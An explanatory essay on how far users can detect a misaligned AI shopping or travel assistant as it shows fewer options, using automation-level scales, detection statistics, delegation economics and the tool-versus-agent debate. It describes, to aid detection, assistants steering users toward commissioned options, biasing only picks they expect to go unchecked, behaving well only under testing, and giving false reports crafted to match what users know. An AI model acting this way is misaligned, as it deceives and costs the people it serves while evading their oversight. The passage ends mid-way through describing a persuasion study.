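# Whether users can still notice a misaligned assistant as it shows them fewer options

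## What does narrowing the options mean, and what counts as noticing misalignment?

AI assistants take requests in ordinary language and help people choose something or get something done. They differ a lot in how much of the choice they leave to the user. Some return a long list of options, some a short list, and some a single answer. Newer ones, usually called agents, can carry out the task and report afterwards. An assistant is misaligned with its user when its choices systematically depart from the user's interests, for example because its maker earns more from some choices than from others. A user who sees fewer options may have less evidence of misalignment. A stronger hypothesis is that narrowing the options leaves users unable to notice misalignment at all. Testing it requires fairly exact definitions of narrowing and noticing.

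Suppose a traveller asks an assistant for a flight from Boston to Lisbon in the second week of May, and forty flights would get her there. Those forty are the available set, meaning all the options that exist for a decision, whether or not the user sees them. The shown set is the options the assistant puts before her. The assistant might list all forty flights with prices, times and baggage rules. It might list only three, which shrinks the shown set but not the available set. It might name only its pick, a $470 flight. Or it might buy the $470 ticket and tell her afterwards.

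Suppose another flight, at $410, had similar hours and baggage rules and was otherwise just as good for her. Her loss, the gap between the pick and the best option in the available set, is $60 however she ended up on the $470 flight, but her chances of finding out depend on how she ended up on it. The finished purchase also contains smaller decisions she never saw, such as the seat and the refund terms. These are unconsulted choices, which an assistant makes without asking, within a task the user gave it. If the assistant had found a wedding invitation in her email and booked the trip with no request from her, that would be an unasked action.

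Products now on the market cover much of this range. Google's AI Mode, a conversational version of its search engine, answers a flight request with "the best options available" (Byers, 2026, *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search*), at prices from more than 300 partner airlines and travel sites. The user then buys the ticket elsewhere. Engadget's *Google expands AI Mode's flight and event booking features* describes a Google checkout that goes further by tracking an item's price and, if the shopper has given permission, buying it once the price is low enough. Booking.com has an agent that can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants (Dent, 2026, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*). Some sellers object to such agents, and United Airlines banned them from booking its flights in November 2026, citing security risks and possible breaches of federal rules, according to CBS News'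 *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*.

### The ten-level scale

Engineers developed a vocabulary for these differences while working on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and set out ten ways of dividing the work between operator and computer. Most later writers use a condensed version, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) built into a broader model in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. Here is the condensed version, applied to the traveller.

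| Level | What the machine does | What the traveller gets | What she loses at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Her own search | Nothing |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Forty flights | Nothing |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | Three flights | Most of the alternatives |
| 4 | Suggests one | One flight | The rest of the alternatives |
| 5 | Acts on the suggestion if the user approves | One flight and a "book" button | The job of carrying it out |
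| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | A ten-minute countdown | The decision, unless she is quick |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the user | A ticket and a message | The decision |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the user only on request | A ticket, and an answer if she asks | The automatic report |
| 9 | Acts, and selects whether to inform the user | A ticket and perhaps a message | Any say over the report |
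| 10 | Acts without involving the user at all | A charge on her card | The report |

The traveller loses the alternatives at levels 3 and 4, while still fully in charge of whether to fly and on what. The traveller keeps the decision through level 5, has only a limited time to make it at level 6, and loses it at level 7. The report disappears between levels 8 and 10. So a rule can protect the decision without protecting the alternatives. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), guidance from the US aviation regulator, advises designers of systems for riskier and more uncertain tasks to go no further than suggesting a preferred option, which is level 4. This keeps a person in charge, but the person may have nothing on screen to compare the suggestion with.

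It matters a lot here whether the other options stay visible beside the suggestion. The Aerospace Corporation's *Key Issues in Human Systems Integration* (2020) paraphrases the 1978 scale, and in that paraphrase they do stay visible at level 3, where the computer offers options and recommends one. The later, condensed version has no such level. In the paraphrase, the computer at level 9 also selects what information the human receives, and at level 10 it selects whether the human receives any. The condensed version includes only the decision whether to inform the human. For the traveller, the decision about what to tell her could easily matter more, since "Booked, $470, arrives 9:40" is true but doesn't reveal the $410 flight.

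A single number also can't show how automation varies within a task. Parasuraman and colleagues split a task into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out) and noted that one system can automate each to a different degree. When a user books a flight, AI Mode does nearly all of the searching and sorting but leaves the purchase to them, so judging it by the purchase alone would understate its automation. This is a problem for level 2, because a "complete" list includes only what the assistant collected, and nothing on the screen shows that a seller is missing.

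The scale describes designs and doesn't establish what people notice. In a reply to their colleague Kaber, the human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models of this kind may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems. Only experiments can show whether people at level 7 notice less than people at level 3.

### Misalignment, error and lack of skill

Nobody can tell from the $470 ticket alone why the assistant picked it. The assistant may have misread a price. That is random error, which doesn't consistently favour any one airline over many bookings.

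The assistant may also have missed the cheaper ticket because it wasn't capable enough to get it. The consultancy Bain tested agents that operate a web browser on airline sites, and found that they regularly stalled on things like date pickers and fare selectors. Some looped for 10 to 20 minutes, then gave up and sent the booking to an online travel agency or a price-comparison site. Online agencies dominated the agents' bookings as a result. Bain's explanation is that the airlines built those pages for people, with security checks that break automated visits. A traveller who saw only the results might well conclude that somebody was paying the agent to favour online agencies.

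Lack of skill can therefore produce a consistent bias in one direction, which is harder to distinguish from misalignment than random error is. One way to tell them apart is to look at easy cases. If the bias comes from lack of skill, it should shrink when the airline's site is simple, and shrink again when a more capable model takes over. A misaligned assistant would keep choosing the $470 flight even when it could easily choose the $410 one. Greater skill would not correct this, and might even help the assistant do it more smoothly.

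Misalignment can also arise without anyone planning it. A company that trains its assistant to maximise completed bookings may get one that prefers whatever is quickest to book. Steering is narrower than misalignment and means moving a user towards an option for reasons other than the user's interests, such as commissions or advertising. Byers told the trade publication PhocusWire that travel in AI Mode sometimes takes "the organic path" and sometimes includes ads, and that Google would experiment in this area. This shows a possible motive for steering, but not that Google steers users. PhocusWire had earlier reported that Google planned to let users choose the booking partner by price and terms, which would remove at least one choice that could otherwise be made without consulting them.

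The user's interests also go beyond price. If the $410 flight had left at five in the morning, a good assistant might have picked the $470 one for her sake, and a traveller who compared only fares would have wrongly accused it of misalignment.

### Four steps to noticing

The traveller can't notice that her assistant is misaligned unless she does four things. She has to see the relevant facts, compare the assistant's pick with something else, be attentive while she does so, and then attribute the loss to the assistant's aims rather than to bad luck or clumsiness.

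She may lose some of the facts at level 3, when the assistant stops showing her most of the alternatives, and again from level 8, when she may not learn what it bought. If the assistant searches selectively, the facts are already incomplete at level 2.

At level 3 the user can still compare flights, but only the three the assistant chose to show. From level 4 she has to find her own point of comparison, such as what she paid last year, a second website, or a friend who flew the same week. She may not bother because of automation bias, the habit of following a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. The FAA lists accepting automated decisions without cross-checking as one result of this bias. From level 7 the comparison also comes late, since fares change and the $410 seat may no longer be on sale when she looks.

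Higher levels also require less of the traveller's attention. At levels 2 and 3, she has to look at the flights to get a ticket. At level 5 she only has to click, and at level 6 doing nothing counts as consent. From level 7 on, nothing in the process requires her attention, and automation complacency, the reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked, has the most opportunity to develop.

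Attribution is hard at every level. The FAA treats detecting a fault and diagnosing it as separate tasks, and the traveller can likewise know that she overpaid by $60 without knowing why. The FAA also requires designers to make automation failures unambiguously obvious to the user and to build in automatic self-tests. These requirements make sense for a broken sensor but help much less with a misaligned assistant, which could pass every self-test because nothing in it has broken. To infer the assistant's aim from a loss, she generally needs several bookings and some idea of who gained from them. At level 9 the assistant also selects which of its purchases she hears about, so her sample may be skewed.

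### Hits and false alarms

Detection has to mean correctly judging whether an assistant is misaligned, so false alarms count as errors. A traveller who distrusts every assistant will never miss a misaligned one, but her distrust doesn't help her tell which ones are misaligned. In an invented example, five kinds of user each judge the same 1,000 assistants, 50 of which are misaligned.

| User | Suspects, of the 50 misaligned (hits) | Suspects, of the 950 others (false alarms) | Share of suspicions that are right |
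|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts every assistant | 0 | 0 | no suspicions |
| Suspects every assistant | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Tosses a coin | 25 | 475 | 5% |
| Compares fares, suspects readily | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Compares fares, waits for strong evidence | 26 | 19 | 58% |

The user who suspects every assistant is right 5% of the time, as is the coin-tosser, because 5% of the assistants are misaligned. When misalignment is rarer, even careful users' suspicions are right less often. If only 10 of the 1,000 assistants were misaligned, the readily suspicious comparer would correctly suspect 8 and wrongly suspect 99, so about one suspicion in thirteen would be right. The FAA likewise says of warning systems that when the event is rare, most alarms can be false even if the system is very sensitive, and that users who hear too many false alarms start to ignore the alarms or switch them off.

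The last two users in the table are equally good at telling the two kinds of assistant apart. They differ in how much evidence they want before they speak up. Psychologists separate the two with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which converts each rate into a position on the normal curve and subtracts one from the other:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

With hits at 80% and false alarms at 10%, d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. It is also about 2.1 with hits at 52% and false alarms at 2%, and it is zero for someone who guesses by tossing a coin.

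Suppose people who are shown one flight complain about a misaligned assistant less often than people who are shown forty. They may be worse at telling misaligned assistants from well-aligned ones, or they may be less inclined to complain about any assistant. To find out which, a researcher has to include well-aligned assistants and count the complaints about those too.

### Lost ability and unused ability

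Suppose the traveller takes the $470 flight and notices nothing, and we then offer her $500 to find out whether she could have done better. If she checks two airline sites and finds the $410 flight in fifteen minutes, she had the ability all along but had not used it. If the fares have since changed and nobody recorded them, no reward would let her find out, and she has lost the ability, at least for that ticket.

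A user can sensibly skip checking the assistant's bookings. Suppose she values the 15 minutes a check takes at $10 and believes that one booking in ten costs her an extra $60. Even a check that never fails would save her only $6 on average, so she is right to skip it. But if finding one overpriced booking would lead her to drop the assistant, the saving would extend to every later trip, and an occasional check may well be worthwhile for someone who flies each week. Checking may also be worthwhile if the other fares are one click away, since it then takes almost no time.

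Skill falls somewhere between the two. A person who has not compared fares for years may do it badly on the first try and well on the fifth. The FAA warns that automation can erode manual skills and suggests periodic manual control to maintain them. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how designers automate normal industrial operations but leave human operators responsible for abnormal conditions. It argues that automation can worsen the problems with human operators that it was supposed to remove. The traveller with the finished ticket is in a similar position.

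At levels 3 to 6, narrowing mostly makes checking harder, since the other flights are still on sale to anyone who looks. From level 7, the evidence can disappear if nobody saves it. A saved copy of the forty fares, with the time of the search, would let her check a ticket that the assistant bought weeks ago.

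## What can a user infer from a full list, a short list, one pick or a finished action?

A saved copy of the fares would show the traveller how much she lost on a ticket, but not why the assistant picked it. To infer its aims from her losses, she needs some idea of how an assistant's aims affect its picks. Economists have studied this relationship in human advisers. *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2011) models an adviser who weighs commissions from two competing firms against a concern, due to liability, ethics or reputation, that the customer gets the more suitable product.

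The same description fits an AI assistant. Say that the user values option x at u(x), and that choosing x also brings a benefit b(x) to someone else, such as a commission for the company that runs the assistant. The assistant picks whichever option has the highest value of

u(x) + k·b(x)

where k is the weight it puts on the other party's benefit. With k = 0 it picks what is best for the user. With k = 2 it treats a dollar of commission as worth two dollars of the user's money. Detection then means telling k above 0 from k = 0, using only what the user can see. Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart (2024), in *Simple Delegated Choice*, use nearly the same form: a value that both sides share, plus a known bias for or against each action.

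Under the formula, the user loses at most k times the extra commission on any one pick, because the assistant passes over her best option only when that amount at least equals her loss. If every option pays the same commission, even an assistant with a large k picks her best option. Inderst and Ottaviani find something similar when the two firms are equally cost-efficient. The firms' incentives to steer the adviser balance out, and customers get the right products however little the adviser cares about suitability. Nobody could detect such an adviser's k from the recommendations, though it would matter once one firm paid more.

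### Four fares

Suppose the available set is four otherwise equal fares at $300, $340, $395 and $420, and only the $340 fare pays a commission, of $20. The traveller's value for each fare is simply minus its price. The assistant therefore compares −300 with −340 + 20k, and picks the $340 fare if k is above 2. Suppose k is 3, so she loses $40. (With k = 1 the assistant would pick the $300 fare here, and would go wrong only when the two fares were less than $20 apart.)

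She doesn't know k or which fare pays commission. From past trips, she expects the cheapest fare to follow a normal distribution with a mean of about $330 and a standard deviation of $40.

| What she sees | What she can compare the pick with | How the $340 pick looks |
|---|---|---|
| All four fares | The $300 fare | $40 too dear |
| $340, $395 and $420 | The $395 fare | The best by $55 |
| $340 only | Her memory of past fares | Ordinary |
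| A receipt for $340 | Her memory, if she thinks of it | Ordinary, or she never considers it |

A user who checks the full list can see the $40 loss. But in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), only about 11% of the people who saw promoted placements reported any bias. A user who does notice the loss still has to allow for honest mistakes. Suppose 5% of assistants are misaligned, a misaligned one would always make this pick, and a well-aligned one would make it by mistake 2% of the time. The chance that the assistant is misaligned is then about 72%. If well-aligned assistants make the mistake 10% of the time, the chance is only 34%.

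She can infer much less from the single pick. An honest assistant would pick a fare of $340 or more about 40% of the time, because the cheapest fare is often that high. The pick might even reassure her. If she thinks a misaligned assistant would add $40 on average, she expects its picks to average $370, and $340 is closer to what she expects from an honest one. Her estimate that the assistant is misaligned should then fall slightly, from 5% to about 4%. The price would have to reach about $396 before an honest assistant had less than a 5% chance of picking a fare that expensive. Even the $395 fare, a loss of $95, falls just below that threshold.

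For a traveller who trusts it, the short list is worse than the lone pick, because it leaves out the $300 fare and so seems to prove that she got the best deal. If she suspects that the assistant omits fares, the $395 and $420 fares don't help her, and she again has to rely on her memory. Which fare is missing matters more than how many are, since a list of $300 and $340 would reveal the loss as well as the full list does. If someone other than the assistant had chosen two of the other three fares at random to show beside the pick, the $300 fare would have been included two times in three. But with forty flights, two random alternatives would include the best one only about 5% of the time.

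A user can infer the same thing from a $340 receipt as from a single $340 pick, if she stops to think about it, but by the time she has the receipt, the $300 fare may be gone.

### Many purchases

People who use an assistant regularly accumulate evidence about it. Suppose commission changes a fifth of the assistant's picks, and the traveller detects half of the biased picks she compares with other fares. Each comparison then has a 10% chance of exposing a loss, and n comparisons have a 1 − 0.9ⁿ chance of exposing at least one. If she compares every pick, this chance reaches 95% after 29 decisions. If she compares one pick in ten, the chance per decision falls to 1%, and she needs 299 decisions to reach 95%.

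She makes about thirty comparisons either way, but at one trip a month, 29 decisions take nearly two and a half years and 299 take almost 25 years. If each biased pick costs her an extra $50, she loses about $290 on average over 29 decisions and $2,990 over 299. An assistant that makes ten small purchases a day would reach 299 decisions in a month.

These figures leave out false alarms. Suppose a well-aligned assistant's honest mistakes cause an apparent loss in 2% of comparisons. If the traveller accuses an assistant at the first loss, over 29 comparisons she catches 95% of misaligned assistants but also accuses 44% of well-aligned ones. If she waits for a second loss, she catches 80% and wrongly accuses 11%. To catch 95% while wrongly accusing fewer than 5%, she needs to make about 90 comparisons and wait for the fifth loss.

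The arithmetic also assumes that the assistant can't tell which picks the traveller will compare. If it can, it may bias only the others. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a theoretical result by Chen and colleagues in which whoever delegates the work gives the AI a mixture of tests and real tasks without revealing which is which. If the AI has imperfect recall and there are enough tests, misaligned AIs either slip up eventually or behave well to avoid getting caught. The traveller benefits in both cases, but if the assistant behaves well, she never finds out what it would have done unwatched.

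Suppose instead that she never compares fares but keeps all her receipts. With a fifth of picks costing an extra $50, she overpays by $10 on average. The prices she pays also vary by about $40 for ordinary reasons such as the season. For a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of catching the overcharge, she needs

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × 40 / 10)² ≈ 99 purchases.

A user would need 25 purchases to notice an average overcharge of $20 and 7 to notice one of $40, because halving the overcharge roughly quadruples the number needed.

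The figure of 99 purchases also assumes she knows the fair average, which is $330 here. If she wrongly believes it is $340, she won't detect a $10 overcharge no matter how many receipts she checks. If she believes it is $320, then after 99 purchases she has an 80% chance of accusing an assistant that did nothing wrong. She could estimate the average by booking some trips herself, but she would then need about 198 trips that she booked and 198 that the assistant booked. The list avoids this problem because it shows the pick and the alternatives for the same route on the same day, so the season affects them equally.

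Knowing who pays commission would also help the user, even without a list. Suppose the best fare pays commission a quarter of the time. An honest assistant's picks would then pay commission 25% of the time, compared with 45% for this assistant's. With the same error rates as before, she could tell the two apart after about 32 purchases without looking up any fares. She would need truthful commission labels on her receipts and some way of knowing the 25% figure.

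### Asking again without the first pick

*Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) works out what a user can learn about an AI's preferences from its picks alone. In the paper's model, the user knows which options are on each menu but can't see how the AI reads it. The AI picks its favourite from the options it thinks are there. It may overlook some options, or pick something that isn't on the menu, like a political science paper when the user asked for an economics one.

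The misreadings must satisfy one condition, called monotonicity. If a long menu includes everything on a short one, the AI's reading of the long menu must include every option in its reading of the short one.

This gives the traveller a simple test. She asks for a flight and gets the $340 pick, then asks again with that flight ruled out and gets the $300 one. Since the assistant picked the $300 fare from the shorter menu, it must have considered it there. By monotonicity, it had also considered that fare the first time and still preferred the $340 one. She has found the bias by seeing one option at a time. Kops and Tsakas prove that chaining together pairs of picks like this reveals everything about the AI's ranking that can be inferred from its picks.

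It's a good test, but an assistant could defeat it by answering $395 the second time. The model doesn't cover an assistant that anticipates the test, or one whose picks vary from day to day. The test also requires the traveller to remove the right option. In one of Kops and Tsakas's examples, the picks show that the AI ranks x above y, but the third option, z, could be anywhere in its ranking. An AI's recommendations can all suit the user even if its preferences differ from hers. Similarly, an assistant that has never had to choose between a commission and a cheaper fare will show no sign of misalignment in its past picks, whatever its k.

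Without monotonicity, a user may learn nothing about the AI's preferences from its picks. Suppose the AI always picks something on the menu but can overlook any of the other options, in no consistent pattern. Each pick could then be the only option it considered, and Kops and Tsakas prove that its preferences are completely unidentifiable. The browser agents that Bain saw stall on date pickers and fare selectors may come close to this, because a failure to load the $300 fare would explain almost any other pick.

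A stricter condition, double monotonicity, lets a user work out the AI's whole ranking from its picks. It requires that the AI's reading of one menu include its reading of another only when the first menu really includes the second. The AI can then misread menus only by consistently mixing up labels, such as swapping the names of two flights everywhere, and the user can detect this by giving it menus with one option each. However, the proof assumes that she sees the AI's pick from every possible menu. Four fares make 15 menus and the forty flights to Lisbon make about 1.1 trillion, though picks from the right two menus may be enough to reveal a biased assistant.

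A ranking also reflects both what the assistant wants and what it believes. It might pick the $340 fare because it thinks the $300 one carries a $60 baggage fee. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in four simplified medical tasks. They asked language models for the probability of an illness and, separately, for a decision, then calculated how bad each kind of error would have to be to best explain the decisions. The same decision can imply different priorities depending on the probability. If a model diagnoses an illness it considers 20% likely, it must be treating a missed illness as at least four times as bad as a false diagnosis. If it considers the illness 60% likely, the same diagnosis is consistent with treating a missed illness as the lesser error.

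Asking the assistant about its priorities worked poorly, although it would be easier than inferring them from its behaviour. The costs the models reported in general terms matched only 24% to 58% of their decisions, depending on the model, while the costs calculated from their behaviour matched 61% to 82%. All four configurations used models from 2025, and newer models may report their priorities more accurately.

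### When the user doesn't know what else was available

A traveller who sees only one pick or a receipt doesn't know what the other options were, so she can't use most of Kops and Tsakas's results. She is more like the principal in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010). The principal lets an agent with different preferences choose a project, and can verify the chosen project but doesn't know which others were available. The principal decides in advance which kinds of project to allow, and the agent picks its favourite from those, so the solution doesn't depend on detecting misalignment.

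A working paper of the same title by Armstrong and Vickers (2008) gives the full reasoning. The principal should forbid some projects that would leave it better off than doing nothing. Forbidding a barely worthwhile project loses the principal almost nothing, and it sometimes forces the agent to choose a much better one. The rule should be stricter for projects that the agent likes more, at least if the principal doesn't care about the agent's payoff. It should generally also be stricter when the agent has more projects to choose from. In one example, projects are worth between −1 and 1 to the principal. For the type of project that the agent likes most, the principal should insist on at least 0.33 if the agent has two projects on average, 0.71 if it has ten and 0.93 if it has fifty.

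For the traveller, the obvious rule is a price cap. If the assistant can't spend more than $320, it will book the $300 fare instead of the $340 one. She saves $40 without learning anything about k. But she estimates that the cheapest fare will be above $320 about 60% of the time, and then even an honest assistant will find nothing it can book. She also has to stick to the cap. Armstrong and Vickers note that a principal who hears that no permitted project exists may be tempted to widen the rule, and an agent that expected this would have less reason to follow the rule.

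Asking for a list helps less than a user might expect. Armstrong and Vickers show that a list adds nothing if the principal can verify only the chosen project, because the agent can report whatever other projects would get its favourite approved. If the principal can check every listed project without effort and knows that there are exactly two, he can demand to see both and take the better one. This fails if he doesn't know how many there are, or if the agent can make up an inferior project to pad the list. A traveller shown three fares would notice that one was missing if she knew there were four, but she would rarely know the number.

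Hidden commissions make the traveller's task even harder. Armstrong and Vickers (2009), a later version of the working paper, add the case in which the principal can't observe the agent's payoff. A traveller who can't see which fares pay commission can't set a lower cap for them. Classic models of delegation assume that the principal knows the agent's bias, an assumption that *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) calls unrealistic for AI systems. Repetition doesn't reveal the missing options by itself either. In *Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice* (2023), the principal deals with the same agent over many rounds but can still choose only among the options that the agent submits.

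Rules can nonetheless protect a user quite well, even if she can't detect misalignment. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, prove that in their model a well-chosen minimum standard gives the principal at least half the expected net value of searching optimally herself. This guarantee covers the worst case and doesn't depend on her noticing that the agent is misaligned.

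### Users who are unsure what they want

The model assumes that the user knows u(x). This is reasonable for identical seats at different prices, but people often have no settled idea of what a thing is worth to them. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked the most they would pay for each. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

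Students like these could hardly judge whether a keyboard recommended on its own at $40 was a bad deal. But if an assistant showed them the keyboard and the trackball at the same price and recommended the trackball, nearly all of them could see that something was wrong. So a list may help unsure users even more than it helps the traveller, who at least has her $330 to go by.

Her idea that $330 is a normal price may also shift. If the assistant happens to mention a $420 fare first, it may rise until $340 looks cheap. Experience may not correct this. In a second experiment, Ariely and colleagues asked people how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. Those who had first considered an offer of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had considered 10 cents asked for about 40. The effect did not shrink as people heard more of the noise.

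Preferences can even reverse when people see options together. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) review many studies of such reversals, and *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (2023), a preregistered replication of three earlier studies by Hsee, was mostly successful. Ariely and colleagues recount an example in which people judged two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and one who would bring 5,000 but had a drink-driving conviction. People who judged them separately favoured the first candidate, while people who compared them side by side favoured the second, apparently because the number of jobs is hard to judge without another number to compare it with.

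The side-by-side judgement may not always be the right one. The traveller will take only one flight, and a list may make her care about a difference that she would never notice on board. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec also found, in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, that people sometimes have no prior sense of whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it. In those cases, it's unclear what would count as a loss, and so what k would mean.

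The assistant may also influence what the user wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that training methods which assume fixed preferences can implicitly reward AI systems for changing them. If a user's tastes have shifted towards the assistant's picks, she will see no loss when she judges those picks by her current tastes. To notice the shift, she would need a record of what she used to want.

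Even when a user's tastes stay the same, bias can enter when the assistant finds out what they are. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested this with simulated shoppers. One AI asked the shopper a question, and another made the pick without knowing about any sponsor. In one example, two shoppers with opposite tastes were choosing between two pairs of headphones, one much more comfortable than the other. The first AI asked whether comfort or battery life mattered more, and both shoppers honestly answered comfort because neither cared much about battery life. Both got the comfortable pair, which was the better choice for one shopper (0.801 against 0.530 on Li's scale) and the worse choice for the other (0.525 against 0.760).

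Nobody could tell from the conversation which shopper had lost. The pick followed properly from the answer, so testing the AI that made it would give k = 0. The shopper who lost could still notice if she saw both pairs, because she knows her own tastes. When Li told the questioning AI to ask about the sponsored product's strong point and leave out its rival's, the sponsored product's share of the picks rose from 40% to 70%, and the shopper did worse in 12 of 40 cases. When Li told it only that the platform benefited from one product and that it should stay helpful, the picks didn't change. These small tests with invented preferences show that an assistant's questions can influence the pick in this way, but they don't show that shopping assistants do this.

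Users may convey their preferences better by making choices than by answering the assistant's questions. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), about half of the subjects conveyed their preferences to an AI better through their past choices than through a written description, and a quarter did better with the description. A user who only approves single picks gives the assistant fewer real choices to learn from. Some of its later mistakes may then look like bias when it has only misunderstood what she wants.

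### Losses that nobody observes

The $300 fare was a definite price, so somebody could have recorded it. If the assistant picks a plumber, a hotel or a doctor, the user experiences only the one it picked. She may know that the hotel was dull, but not whether another would have been better. A list made beforehand would help her less than it would with fares, because it would contain descriptions and ratings of the other hotels but not her experience of staying in them.

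A misaligned assistant can also give a false report that is consistent with everything the user knows. In Fudenberg and Liang's example, a risky treatment works for 40% of patients, and an AI can see an attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the worst case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients for whom the treatment works. The AI instead reports that it works for nobody in the smaller group and for two thirds of the larger group. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the known success rate. The user then treats the entire larger group, and none of them benefit.

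Following up the treated patients would expose this lie, because the treatment would fail for all of them. The lie would be much harder to expose if nobody could tell afterwards whether a treatment had worked, or if the AI lied about only a few patients. Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting how many patients the AI can affect. If only 25% of patients need treatment, and the AI's information separates just 1% of them from the rest, it can cause at most that 1% to be treated wrongly. A user can limit an assistant's influence in a similar way, for example by letting it choose her restaurants but not her surgeon.

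Some steering requires no bad option or false statement. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, point out that an accurate and balanced answer can still steer the user towards a purchase. Suppose the traveller asks about the weather in Lisbon, and the assistant answers correctly and offers to find her a hotel with a pool. She books one and enjoys it. To detect steering, she would have to know whether she would have booked that hotel without the offer. A company could detect it by comparing many users who got the suggestion with many who didn't, but the traveller sees only her own booking.

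## Can a list of options hide the assistant's bias?

If the assistant had shown the traveller a page of Lisbon hotels instead of offering to find her one, she could have compared its suggestion with others, and she would have made the booking herself. People who worry about AI have long disagreed about how much protection this gives. Their best-known argument about it concerns machines far more capable than a travel assistant.

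### Tools that show and agents that act

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a criticism of the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He argued, among other things, that the institute neglected the difference between tools and agents. Both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what the best action would lead to and which other actions scored well. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings and get another.

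Karnofsky thought that even an AI much more intelligent than people would be far safer as a tool. This requires that the calculation can be separated from the action, as he believed it was in nearly all existing software. The display must also be honest. He expected it to be, because a tool's instructions don't tell it to maximise anything in the world, so it has no reason to trick anyone. Finally, the user must understand the display well enough to turn down a bad option.

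The premise that the machine is honest covers only its own motives. Somebody still has to choose the scoring rule, P, and a company that earns commissions could include them in it. A hotel finder would then rank hotels by their value to the user plus a multiple of the commission, even if it had no goals of its own and was not designed to deceive. A summary that broke each score into its parts would expose this, but the company would have little reason to provide one.

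Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents also does more to keep the decision with the user than to ensure that she can compare options. A map that shows a single route is still a tool, although the driver can't compare that route with others unless she asks for them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied the same year that the summary was much harder to get right than it sounded. A chess computer's full reason for a move is a search through billions of positions, which nobody can read. Designers could require the machine to give explanations that people understand and accept, but then it would be choosing its output partly for its effect on people, which could reintroduce manipulation. He also pointed out that planning software doesn't examine every possibility. Google Maps doesn't check them all, so its search method affects which routes the driver sees even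 if nobody has tried to hide anything.

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* argued that if a superintelligent machine listed its plans for ending human suffering, the good ones might not be on the list. People would also have to judge the plans by the machine's own summaries. Asking for several summaries and choosing the best wouldn't help, because people wouldn't know what the summaries were supposed to describe. Armstrong thought spot checks would help a little. People who carry out a plan themselves can stop halfway when they see where it is going, but he argued that the machine would therefore propose only plans that nobody would want to stop until it was too late. He concluded that a tool seemed only slightly safer than an agent.

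One commenter objected that Karnofsky had imagined a transparent machine and Armstrong an opaque one. That difference explains much of the disagreement. A user has good reason to trust a list if she can inspect how the machine found, scored and described its options, but otherwise she depends on whoever composed it.

Karnofsky later became less confident in the tool approach. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he wrote that deep learning seemed to make transparency very hard to achieve, and that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions, might make agents easier to build than tools. He still thought tools had potential, but saw a greater risk that the approach would prove infeasible.

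Even if tools are safer, people may not keep using them. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will beat tools commercially, because a person who has to approve everything slows the machine down. If human review takes up half the time of a trading decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent, since a system that can choose what data to collect and how long to think learns better than one that can't. His best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves. Later, players mainly chose between moves that several programs suggested, and from about 2007 the humans' mistakes increasingly decided the games.

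Consumer products have also moved toward showing fewer options. A 2025 Fortune article covered both Google's checkout agent and a free ChatGPT tool that writes gift-buying guides. But many assistants still show several options, and researchers have tested what people notice in those cases.

### A bookshop with hidden promotions

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, published in April 2026, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 regular eBook readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. They expected to receive the book afterwards. A fifth of the books they saw were "sponsored", but participants didn't know this unless they were in the group that got a warning. The software chose the sponsored books at random, so they were no better or worse on average than the others.

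Some participants used an ordinary search page with ten results, where the two sponsored books came first. Everyone else talked to a chatbot that fetched five books at a time, one of them sponsored, and displayed them in a row with the sponsored book at the front. These participants fell into four groups:

- For the placement group, the chatbot described all the books neutrally, using their original descriptions.
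- For the persuasion group, it had instructions to talk people into taking the sponsored books.
- For the disclosure group, it had the same instructions, but participants got a warning that it would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of them.
- For the concealment group, it had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

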